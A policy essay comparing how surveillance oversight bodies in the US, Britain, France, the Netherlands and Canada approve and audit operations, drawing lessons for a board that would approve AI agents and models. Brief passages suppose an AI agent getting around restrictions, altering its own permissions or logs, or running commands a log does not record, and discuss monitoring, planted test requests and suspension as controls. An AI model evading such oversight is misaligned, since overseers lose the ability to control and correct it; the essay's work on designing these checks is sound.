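| At the start | 10% | 20% | 2% | 80 |
| Later, if the services learned the rules and the board became stricter | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Later, if the board stopped paying attention | 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 96 |

The kind of request can also change. Intelligence Online's *French wiretap watchdog keeps close eye on services' 'hacking'* (2026) reported a sharp increase in the use of hacking to reach encrypted messages. Hacking is among the most intrusive techniques, yet the commission's unfavourable opinions fell from 803 in 2024 to little more than half that number in 2025. This doesn't show that the commission became careless, but it would be easier to accept that better dialogue explains the fall if somebody had checked a sample of the approvals.

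### What judges change and why they refuse

An outsider who can't see a board's files can still learn something from the changes it makes and the reasons it gives. Boasberg said he used to ask the government, for example, how the judges knew that the target would use the computer it wanted to watch, "as opposed to his wife", and how they knew that a suspicious contact wasn't innocent. A board that asks such questions is clearly reading its files, and the answers can protect uninvolved people.

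The annual figures don't show what the judges changed in the surveillance orders they modified. The law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish the number of modified orders but not the changes, according to its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. A more useful report would compare the size of the request with the size of the approval. For AI cyber operations, the board could publish how much it cut, on average, the number of machines the system may enter and the number of days it may run, without naming any targets.

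Applicants could learn to pad their requests so that the board had something to cut, as people do with budgets. The board could discourage this by returning padded requests without ruling on them, but it would first have to recognise them. Cuts are therefore better evidence when the board explains why the original request went too far.

In January 2025, the American court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The law requires probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, "each of the facilities or places" under surveillance, such as a phone line or an online account. The court found that the government had not shown this. It had appointed an amicus because the case raised new or significant questions of law. The Justice Department had to give Congress the classified opinion within 45 days. The office that coordinates American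 intelligence published a redacted version on 11 July (ODNI, 2025).

This refusal is stronger evidence of scrutiny than the approval rates in the table. The judge applied one requirement of the statute to one technique and gave reasons that other lawyers can check, although the redactions hide most of the facts. The Justice Department's count of surveillance applications for 2025 shows no refusals. This may be because the FBI asked in a draft, or because the request was the one that the court carried over from 2024.

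The refusal is even more informative when compared with an earlier approval. In March 2020, Judge Rosemary Collyer approved surveillance of foreign targets based on a new interpretation of the word "facilities" in the same clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons*. The FBI had submitted its draft about 15 months earlier, in December 2018. By comparing the two decisions, applicants and critics can start to work out what the court will allow under that clause. An AI board's early decisions would be valuable for the same reason, because no statute specifies how much risk is acceptable.

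But published refusals are a biased sample of a board's work, because a board could write one excellent refusal a year and approve everything else without scrutiny. Boasberg said that when he approved the surveillance of a suspected spy he was "just signing off" and wrote no opinion. Outsiders can't tell how long he spent reading such a file.

### Faults found after approval

The most direct way to check approvals is to reread the applications. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) does this for ordinary police searches in Utah, where officers apply for warrants through an electronic system. It uses the full text of more than 33,000 applications from three years, along with the system's records of when judges opened and decided each one.

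Judges eventually approved 98 per cent of the applications, and more than 93 per cent on the first attempt. The median review took three minutes. In one case in ten, the judge opened, reviewed and approved the warrant within 60 seconds. After allowing for the applications' length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of them carefully or in full. They also read a random sample of the approved warrants and found cases in which the review had clearly failed.

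The Utah judges approved a smaller share of requests than the surveillance court did in Clarke's figures, so they would seem tougher judging by approval rates alone. But they often decided in minutes, while the surveillance court had its own lawyers write an analysis of each application. A police search is usually simpler than an intelligence wiretap, so three minutes may sometimes be enough, though hardly for a long application.

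Fast review is an old practice, and it can have terrible results. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. In 2020 police in Louisville broke into Breonna Taylor's home and shot her dead. The judge who approved that search had reportedly signed five warrants of the same kind within 12 minutes, and later investigations showed that officers had lied to get the warrant.

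An AI board could easily record how long each member has a file open, but this would catch only the worst cases, since a member can leave a file open without reading it. A second reading by somebody outside the board is much harder to game. The outside reader has to take a random sample of files, because those that drew complaints will contain more faults than usual. The reader should also look for relevant facts missing from the file. Four judges found the Carter Page applications convincing, and the worst faults in those applications were facts that the FBI had left out.

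When an approved AI system later causes harm, the second reader should find out where the review failed. If the file described the danger and the members missed it, the board needs more time or more expertise. If the applicant knew about the danger and kept it out of the file, it should face a penalty. If nobody knew, the board could have read the file perfectly and still approved the system, so testing needs to improve. A single count of "bad approvals" would combine these failures and might lead a government to replace the members when it should have paid for better tests.

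Such reviews take time to reach the public. IPCO sent its newest *Annual Report*, covering 2024, to the prime minister in July 2025, and it was published that December. An AI board on that timetable would be reporting on models that companies had already replaced, so it should probably publish every three months.

### Measuring what the board misses

A second reader can miss the same faults as the first. If two panels read the same files without talking to each other, though, the overlap between their objections gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose both read 200 requests. Panel A objects to 12, Panel B objects to 10, and six of these are the same. Panel A found six of Panel B's ten, so it seems to catch about 60 per cent of the bad requests. The estimated total number of bad requests is

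12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two panels found 16 between them, so about four got past both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that every objection is correct and that the panels' mistakes are unrelated. The second assumption will often be false, because both panels easily find obvious faults and both will almost always miss a fault that the applicant left out of the file. When the panels find and miss the same faults, the method overestimates how many bad requests they catch. In this example, the real number of bad requests might be 40 instead of 20, with most of them undetected because the files were incomplete.

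Double reading is still worth doing, because the disagreements are useful even if the estimate is poor. In the example, the panels disagreed about ten requests. If Panel B was wrong about most of its objections, the board would learn something about *f*, the chance of refusing a sound request. If the technical members found most of the faults that the lawyers missed, the board would know to recruit more technical members.

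Whoever writes a planted request knows whether it is faulty, so the board's decision can be checked against a known answer. In the Netherlands, the CTIVD would be well placed to write these requests, because it checks operations after approval and knows what real requests look like and how operations go wrong. None of the six surveillance boards appears to publish results from such a test.

The test needs enough planted requests to be convincing. A board that caught all ten planted requests might still miss a quarter of bad requests, because a board that catches 74 per cent would catch all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the board were given 30 and caught them all, the same reasoning would put its catch rate at about 90 per cent or better. The French commission could handle 30 extra requests in a few hours, but they would take Canada's commissioner two years.

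A small board can test its members on old cases instead. A new member of an AI release board could receive the evidence that Anthropic's staff had when they cleared Claude Mythos Preview for internal use after 24 hours, without being told which model it was or what happened next. Members who asked how many long tasks the testers had tried would be most likely to do well, since the short tests missed the worst behaviour. Famous cases soon become recognisable, so the board would need a supply of less well-known ones.

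The faults in a test request should resemble those that real reviewers have missed. For example, the request could state that a model had passed all its safety tests and mention in an appendix that the testers had discarded one batch of results. This would be a better test than a missing signature, which would show only whether somebody read the form. The person running the test would hold the discarded results and hand them over if a member asked, so the test would measure whether members ask. That matters more than whether they can spot a contradiction on the page.

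Some planted requests should be sound but look alarming, because otherwise a board could score perfectly by refusing everything. The organiser also has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted request if the board approves it. Members should know that tests happen but not when, because they may behave better when they think they are being tested. The requests shouldn't all arrive in the same week each year, or the board would soon learn when to be careful.

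## Approving a class of actions and checking afterwards

A board that can't review an agent's steps one at a time can approve the rules the agent must follow. Under this approach, called class approval, one decision permits many later actions of a described kind, and the applicant's staff or software decide whether each action fits the description. The American surveillance court has used class approval since 2008 for its largest programme, which collects foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

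### What the court approves each year

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification for each subject they want intelligence on. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade.

Each certification comes with sworn statements from the agency heads and three kinds of rules. Targeting procedures set out how an analyst must establish that someone is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence. Minimisation procedures limit what the agencies keep and share about Americans who appear in the messages. Querying procedures limit how staff search the stored messages. Each agency has its own versions, so the 2020 package contained ten sets of procedures, according to Lawfare's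 *Summary* of that year's ruling.

The judges examine these papers and the agencies' record of breaking earlier rules, and can approve the package for up to a year. They don't approve individual targets. An analyst who wants to collect from an email address writes down the facts that justify it, and Justice Department staff review the decision later. In 2025 the government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702, an average of about 87,000 for each of the four subjects, compared with 606 under individual court orders.

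Klein (2026) told the Senate that getting an individual order is laborious, and a rough calculation supports this. If a judge spent one hour on each of the Section 702 targets of 2025, the court's eleven judges would need about 16 years of full-time work to finish.

The drawback is that small error rates affect many people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) relays a finding by the federal privacy board's staff that agencies follow the targeting rules more than 99 per cent of the time. Even a 1 per cent error rate would mean about 3,500 wrong targets. The board normally has five members but had only one at the time, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

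### The counternarcotics refusal

Congress added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence in April 2024, and the government applied for a certification to cover it. The court refused on 20 February 2025. The judge accepted most of the plan but objected to the NSA's and CIA's rules on Americans (ODNI, 2025). Under the statute, information about a foreigner only has to relate to a threat, while information about an American must be necessary for dealing with it. The agencies' rules for keeping and searching messages didn't state that stricter standard.

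The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version on 9 April. Only the NSA and the CIA may use the messages. The FBI may help with the technical work but doesn't receive the messages for its own investigations.

The court issued only three Section 702 orders in 2025. One was a refusal, which delayed the new collection by just seven weeks. The refusal was still worthwhile because the resulting correction applies to every message that the agencies collect under the certification. Correcting the same fault in a single wiretap application would have protected only the few Americans in touch with that target. A mistake in the rules would also have affected every message collected under the certification.

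### The phone records programme

The court's worst known class approval was for the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had collected them since 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

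Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Although most calls have nothing to do with terrorism, the government argued that all of them were relevant because analysts needed them all, as they couldn't know in advance which ones would reveal a terrorist's contacts. The judge agreed, but didn't explain in the order how "relevant" could cover nearly every call in the country. The court didn't fully defend that reading in writing until August 2013.

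To protect people's privacy, the approval allowed analysts to search the database only for phone numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to certain terrorist groups. The judges relied on this condition each time they renewed the programme, roughly every 90 days.

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the condition since the programme began. An automated system compared each day's new phone records with a list of numbers that interested the agency. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list that month, only 1,935 had passed the test. The NSA had inaccurately described the list to the court, and admitted that no one had a complete technical understanding of the system.

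Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but made the government ask the court's permission before each search, except in an emergency. In September, after the NSA had reviewed its systems, he let the agency approve searches itself again.

All this remained secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that the government had secretly reinterpreted the Patriot Act, but according to Cato Institute (2026), nobody believed it could be that bad. In June 2013 the Guardian published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records every day. According to the government, 14 judges had approved the programme 34 times by that summer.

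The privacy board concluded in January 2014, by three votes to two, that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme. It also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held the programme unlawful because Congress had never authorised collection on that scale. Congress then passed a law under which the bulk collection ended that November.

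### What an opponent or publication would have changed

In 2006 an opposing lawyer could have argued that if every phone record is relevant, the word "relevant" excludes nothing. The judge would probably have had to answer that in writing. The lawyer might still have lost. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York heard both sides and upheld the programme, though the appeals court later reversed that ruling.

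A lawyer arguing about the statute would probably not have found the NSA's list either. Finding it required asking how the software worked, which Justice Department lawyers did at a briefing in January 2009, almost three years after the first approval. A technical expert with access to the system could have asked the same question in the first month.

Publishing the surveillance court's reading of "relevant" in 2006 would probably have done more. The appeals court ruled 23 months after the leak, and publication would have let phone companies and civil liberties groups challenge the reading years earlier. Congress also renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, when most voters did not know what it allowed.

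The court could have published its legal reasoning and kept the names of the companies and the search methods secret. The usual objection is that publication warns terrorists, but USA Today had reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records, so a careful terrorist already had that warning.

The 2015 law created the panel of outside advisers from which the court appoints an amicus, and required the government to publish the court's important opinions, though the government can still delay. It had until 13 September 2026 to release or summarise a Section 702 ruling from March, but hadn't done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. In a speech published by his office (2026), Senator Wyden warned that the government relies on a secret interpretation of Section 702.

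### How the FBI searched Americans' messages

The unpublished ruling concerns searches of messages that the government has already collected. These can include messages from foreign targets to Americans, and the FBI can search its share of them for an American's name. The search must have a foreign intelligence purpose, be based on specific facts and be no broader than necessary.

From about 2016, Justice Department auditors noticed that more and more searches broke these rules. The department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that some staff misunderstood the rules. Others used a "batch job", which ran many names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

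In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI then required a written reason for each search about an American, but let staff pick one from a menu. The violations continued. Staff searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, for members of Congress and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

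Part of the problem was that the software included Section 702 messages in every search by default, so some staff broke the rules without knowing it. In 2021 the FBI reversed the default, made staff write their own reasons and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. Since 2024, the law has required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American beforehand, and the Justice Department to audit it within 180 days.

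These changes greatly reduced the number of such searches. The FBI made 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The inspector general found that the widespread abuse appeared to have stopped, but had only a year of evidence under the new law and wouldn't conclude that the problem was over. Some officials worried that agents had become too cautious and were missing threats.

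Another safeguard required the FBI, from 2018 to 2024, to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. Goitein (2026), who works for the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, told the Senate that the FBI never complied. When the FBI reported that in three months it had made no searches of Americans purely for evidence of a crime, the court replied that this "strains credulity".

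The FBI also had a filter that let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI didn't count this as a search, so it didn't apply the rules on approval and record-keeping. According to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, which relays a Wired report, the Justice Department told the court about the filter in February 2025. The FBI switched it off in March and later restored it with changes.

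The court returned to such filters in its ruling of 17 March 2026. It reportedly ordered the government to rebuild them but approved another year of collection, and the government appealed. Eight days after the ruling, the government reported in a fact sheet that 98.9 per cent of the FBI's searches about Americans complied with the rules. That figure covers only searches the FBI itself had identified as being about Americans. Staff who use a tool that nobody counts as a search can break the rules every day without lowering the rate.

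The audits repaired much of the damage, but it took about eight years. The court could have ended the programme at any yearly renewal, but nearly two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information in 2025. Few judges would end such a source over a faulty filter, and the agencies know this. An approval board therefore needs penalties small enough that it will use them.

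### Inspectors in France and the Netherlands

American judges rely mainly on the government to report its own mistakes. French and Dutch inspectors check for themselves, but their powers have gaps.

France's CNCTR carried out more inspections of the intelligence services in 2023 than in any previous year, according to its *8e Rapport d'activité 2023*. It found few errors in the surveillance itself, but those could seriously harm civil liberties. Less harmful errors in how the services handled the resulting data recurred year after year.

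The commission's access depends on where the data is stored. A central office under the prime minister holds recordings of tapped phone calls, and the commission has direct access to them. The services themselves keep the data from the most intrusive methods, hacked computers and hidden microphones, and the law doesn't give the commission direct access to their systems. The government plans to have the central office hold the data from hacked computers by 2027.

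The Dutch inspectorate, the CTIVD, has direct access to all the relevant systems of both intelligence services. The services' staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. The CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* reports that the inspectorate investigated the services after police arrested two people on suspicion of leaking state secrets. It found that the civilian service had acted unlawfully in three ways. For example, the service had passed on personal data in conversation and made no record of this for four years.

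The TIB could not have prevented that, because nobody needs its approval for a conversation. The inspectorate can find such problems, but outside the temporary law it can usually only report them to ministers and parliament and recommend changes. If the inspectorate finds that an approved operation has gone wrong, the TIB can refuse to renew it, but the renewal may be up to three months away. That may be soon enough for a phone tap, but an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time, so whoever inspects the agent must be able to stop it immediately.

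### An agent that patches government networks

A board that approves a model's release is approving a huge class of actions, because it has to accept whatever millions of users will do with the model within the company's rules. A narrower case better shows how to write the conditions for this kind of approval.

Suppose a government wants an AI agent to install security fixes on 40,000 computers in its ministries. Attackers may start using a newly discovered flaw within hours, so only class approval is fast enough. The board could approve the agent on these terms.

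| Condition | What the approval would require |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Install fixes signed by the software's maker, restart a computer, undo a fix that fails |
| Forbidden actions | Read users' files, create accounts, change its own permissions or logs |
| Computers covered | A fixed list, without those that control hospitals or power stations |
| Pace | 50 computers first, then up to 500 an hour if those 50 still work after an hour |
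| Logging | A separate system records every command and sends the inspectors a copy |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or earlier if the legal authority for the work ends |
| Return to the board | A forbidden action, a new tool, a change of model, or a fix that breaks more than 1 per cent of computers |
| Suspension | The inspector on duty can stop the agent; only the board can restart it |

The board should list the permitted actions instead of letting the agent take "reasonable security measures", a phrase that could be stretched as far as "relevant" was. It could cover reading everybody's email, for instance, since that might well help to catch an intruder. If the board later has to interpret an item on the list, it should publish the interpretation but keep any unfixed flaws secret.

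The limit on pace prevents a repeat of the FBI's batch jobs. At 500 computers an hour, a bad fix that people notice after three hours will have reached 1,500 of them. With the trial, a fault that shows up within an hour reaches only 50. But the full round would take about 81 hours, which gives attackers more than three days. The board could allow a faster pace for flaws that attackers are already using, as long as it sets that pace in advance so that a tired official doesn't have to choose one under pressure.

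The agent shouldn't classify its own actions. FBI staff had to label their searches, and in 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 with the wrong label, most of which hid the fact that the search was about an American. Here, software could compare every recorded command with the permitted list, while inspectors read a random sample to look for subtler problems. If 1 per cent of the actions have such a problem, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time:

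1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same sample would find a problem that affects one action in 10,000 only about 3 per cent of the time, so the inspectors also need reports from the people whose computers stop working.

The expiry date matters because an approval can outlast the law behind it. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the approval from March remains valid for its full year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can therefore continue for nine months after the lapse. Congress was still arguing in November over whether to revive the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

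An abrupt end would also do harm, because the ministries' computers would stay open to attack. Before Section 702 lapsed, two Senate committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. People who depend on a programme will look for a way around its expiry. The board should therefore require a plan for carrying on without the agent.

Judge Walton's remedy would work well here. After a serious breach, the agent could keep proposing fixes, but a person would have to approve each one before the agent installed it. This would impose a real penalty while keeping the computers protected. It works only if the ministries keep enough staff who understand the fixes. Without them, the board will face the same choice as the surveillance court, between tolerating the breach and shutting down something everyone needs.

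### When the model changes

If the supplier replaces the model, the list of permitted actions stays the same, but the tests the board relied on no longer apply. The new model may be better both at finding flaws and at getting around restrictions that block its task. The approval should therefore name the exact model version, and the supplier should have to report every change, including further training and weaker safeguards.

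New tools need the same treatment. The FBI's filter got past the rules because of how the software worked, and an AI agent could too if an update let it run commands that the log didn't record.

Starting again from scratch would be slow. Suppose the board wants to be 95 per cent sure that a new model causes a serious failure in fewer than one fix in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 fixes in a row without such a failure (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 500 fixes a day, that takes 60 days, and by then the supplier may have another model ready. Keeping the old model for those two months could also leave flaws undetected that the new one would have found.

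The ministries could shorten the wait by running both models together. The old model would keep installing fixes while the new one only proposed them, and people would examine the cases where the two disagreed. If the models disagreed on 1 per cent of 30,000 fixes, people would have 300 cases to read. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make, or what the new model does when a fix fails halfway through. The new model should therefore start on a few hundred unimportant computers, and the board could add more as the model's record grows.

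## Appointment, budget and removal

A government that keeps losing before an approval board can respond by appointing friendlier members, dismissing current ones, cutting the board's budget or asking the legislature to remove some of the board's powers. How easily it can do any of this depends on rules that have to be written before the board's first refusal.

### Who picks the members, and for how long

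| Board | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove a member early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The Chief Justice alone | Up to seven years, once only | Congress, by impeaching the judge |
| British Judicial Commissioners | The prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister | Three years, renewable | Both houses of Parliament; the prime minister in a few cases, such as bankruptcy |
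| French CNCTR | Parliament picks its own four members, the highest courts pick the judges, and the head of the telecoms regulator proposes the expert | Six years, once only, for the judges and the expert | Three-quarters of the other members |
| Dutch TIB | The government, from the lower house's list of candidates | Six years, renewable once | The government, on grounds listed in the law |
| Canadian Intelligence Commissioner | The government, on the prime minister's recommendation | Up to five years, renewable once | The government, for misconduct |

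The American rule attracts the most criticism, because one unelected person, the Chief Justice, picks every member of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court without anyone's consent. John Roberts has been Chief Justice since 2005, and no judge may serve on the court for more than seven years, so he has chosen all the current members. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Republican presidents had first appointed ten of the eleven members as judges. Members of Congress proposed letting the chief judges of the regional appeals courts share the choice, or having the Senate confirm each member. The Senate has already confirmed these judges to their ordinary posts, and a second hearing would tempt senators to ask how a nominee would rule on particular programmes. Sharing the choice among several judges would be a simpler way to widen the range of views.

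The president can't dismiss a judge from the American court, and the Chief Justice can't offer her a second term. British and Canadian members have less protection, because they review the prime minister's colleagues and the prime minister decides whether to reappoint them. Joanna Shepherd found in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009) that American state judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them voted more often for the government's side. The effect is probably weaker in Britain and Canada, where many members are retired judges who don't need the job. A single long term would still remove the problem at no extra expense.

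Term length also determines how much of a board one leader can choose. If a board has *n* seats with evenly staggered terms of *L* years, a leader who serves for *t* years fills about

*n* × *t* / *L*

of them. On a nine-member AI board with six-year terms, a four-year president would fill six seats, a clear majority. With 12-year terms he would fill three.

An appeal protects applicants from a board's mistakes, as long as it goes to somebody independent. The American government can appeal to other judges, and a Canadian minister can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal. Until 2024 a Dutch minister could only submit a new request.

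A government can also ignore a board. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush let the NSA wiretap some Americans' international calls without asking the surveillance court. One of its judges, James Robertson, resigned from the court in December 2005, days after newspapers revealed the programme.

### How the Dutch services got their law changed

The Dutch services complained that the 2017 law, which created the TIB, made them too slow against foreign hackers. Hackers can move to a new server within hours, and a service following them might then need a new approval. The government drafted a temporary law to deal with this.

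Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned over the bill in September 2022. He objected that it would remove much of his main job, which was to check the technical risks of hacking in advance. Leaving also freed him to criticise the bill in public.

The Temporary Act took effect on 1 July 2024 and lasts four years. It covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, mainly Russia and China. A service can now add a target's new server or account to an ongoing hack or wiretap without a new request to the TIB. The CTIVD checks these additions and can make binding rulings, whereas before it could only inspect and advise on such operations. When the services explore which internet cables might be useful, they no longer have to justify each data channel separately. Ministers can appeal to the Council of State against binding rulings by either body.

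The Act strengthened prior approval in one respect, by requiring the TIB to also approve the real-time collection of data on who is contacting whom and from where. The change followed from rulings by the European Union's top court.

The services used the new rules for only 1.5 per cent of their requests in 2025. The Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), an early evaluation of the Act for parliament, explains that a problem with the CTIVD's offices kept it from fully supervising the new powers until October 2025. The TIB would not review requests unless the CTIVD could check the operations afterwards, so ministers had to hold back parts of the Act. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the services had exaggerated their need for the new rules.

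The ministers still thought the Act had helped by giving the services a better view of state hackers, letting them keep large datasets for longer and sparing them some repeat requests. They also liked the appeal because it takes disputes quickly to the highest administrative court. Their evidence for these benefits came from interviews inside the two services, which had asked for the law.

The TIB (2025) was less positive, because it could not see from the services' requests to renew operations that hacking under the Act had brought significant extra intelligence. Both sides agreed that it was too early for a full assessment.

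They also disagree about speed. According to the Dutch government, the TIB took more than four weeks over a few of the requests, although the law was meant to make the services faster. The TIB blames the longer rulings it has to write in case of an appeal. In one case, the staff's preparations for an appeal delayed the decision, and the minister then decided not to appeal. Requests under the ordinary law took no longer than before.

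Ministers want a statutory deadline for the TIB's decisions, because the law now requires only that it decide as soon as possible. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), GroenLinks-PvdA members of the lower house asked in writing how the government would keep time pressure from leading to badly reasoned rulings. The ministers replied that the services were testing whether a deadline would work and that the TIB saw drawbacks. A deadline seems reasonable if it is paused while the board waits for answers, and if missing it doesn't count as approval.

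For a conflict between a government and its watchdog, this one was fairly healthy. The ministers went to parliament, accepted an expiry date and published the board's criticism alongside their own evaluation. They didn't dismiss anyone or ignore a ruling. Parliament should be able to change an AI board's legal powers in the same way, because a board can be too strict, and a public vote at least makes the government explain itself.

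### One overseer instead of two

The Dutch government plans to replace the 2017 law in the summer of 2028, when the Temporary Act expires. It now appears to have decided to put prior approval, later supervision and complaints in a single body, as the TIB and the CTIVD have asked. Both bodies also want the new body's supervision to be binding. Their work on operations under the Temporary Act already overlaps so much that they often need to share information, but the 2017 law does not provide for this sharing.

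The main objection is that someone who approved an operation may be reluctant to find fault with it later. The TIB acknowledges the risk of bias, or the appearance of it, but says foreign overseers have experience organising themselves to avoid it. The simplest safeguard would be to have separate staff for approval and inspection, and to bar anyone from inspecting an operation they approved.

Merging approval and inspection into one body has another drawback. When the CTIVD couldn't do its job, the TIB was able to delay the new powers until the CTIVD could. A single body would have to admit that it couldn't inspect properly and refuse requests for that reason. One budget cut would also weaken both approval and inspection.

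### Money and offices

Britain's IPCO already combines the two jobs, and it gets its money from the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants it reviews. In October 2024, IPCO cut the number of judges and their working days, which reduced the judges' available time by 23 per cent. This left less time for each warrant without anyone having to overrule a judge. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was about 4 per cent smaller than the year before, but the cuts came before that budget year, so the smaller budget may not explain them.

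The Dutch arrangement is slightly better because the interior and defence ministers don't directly fund the TIB, the board that reviews them. Its €2.15 million for 2025, about €466 per request, came from the Ministry of General Affairs, which is the prime minister's department. More than 85 per cent of the money goes on pay, so even a small cut would soon mean fewer staff. The government gave the TIB three extra posts for the Temporary Act, and the board expects to need more as the services' budgets rise.

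A board that reads state secrets also needs secure rooms, which it can't quickly find for itself. The TIB had to move twice within seven months. Problems with the CTIVD's offices delayed parts of a national security law by more than a year, although in that case the delay hurt the intelligence services.

A formula fixed for several years could set an AI board's budget according to the number and difficulty of the requests it receives. Companies could pay a levy, whatever the outcome of their requests, into a fund that neither they nor the ministers who send requests control. If the workload doubled, the board would get money for more staff without having to ask companies or ministers whose requests it had just refused.

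### An American board without a quorum

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board advises and reports on counterterrorism programmes but doesn't approve operations. It needs three of its five members for a quorum. Four were in post in January 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). President Trump then dismissed the three Democrats, leaving only one Republican, Beth Williams.

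Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, had received an email the day after Trump took office telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They sued in February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA's phone records searches in 2009. He ruled in May 2025 that Congress had implicitly protected the board's members from dismissal by making the board independent, and he ordered the board to take both men back. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power to dismiss them.

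That court then put the case aside until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In November 2026 the two men's lawyer argued the case before three appeals judges, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The lawyer relied on the history of the statute. Congress had moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause under which members served at the president's "pleasure", according to *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (MLex, 2025). The appeals judges do not appear to have ruled by early December.

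A victory would come too late for Felten, who could have served only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he rejoined a board whose only other member was Williams, it would still be one member short of a quorum.

Williams and the staff still publish reports, under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In April 2026 they published one in favour of Section 702. Senator Wyden told Nextgov that "no one should fall for it", because Williams had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. The report may well be right, but readers can no longer check whether a Democratic member disagreed.

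### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission enforces American consumer protection and competition law. By statute, the president could dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities, and one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the statutory protection against removal was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and he must be free to dismiss them. The majority thought this also served voters, who can punish a president for a bad decision but can't vote out a commissioner.

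The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC members from removal without cause because their work was mostly "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative". Before the ruling, an American approval board could have used the same description to claim protection. The three dissenting justices argued that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and left lower courts to work out who was still protected.

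The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. In the Court's view, an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, as a federal board would if it stopped a company from releasing a model. A board that reviewed the government's own cyber operations would control the president's use of his own forces, so its members would have little more protection from removal.

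On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in her post, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Federal Reserve's exemption rests on a history going back to the country's first national banks, and an AI board has nothing similar. The Court left some questions open, and bodies with no executive power may also keep their protection, which is the best hope for the privacy board's former members. That exception would not help an AI approval board, which would need the power to do more than advise.

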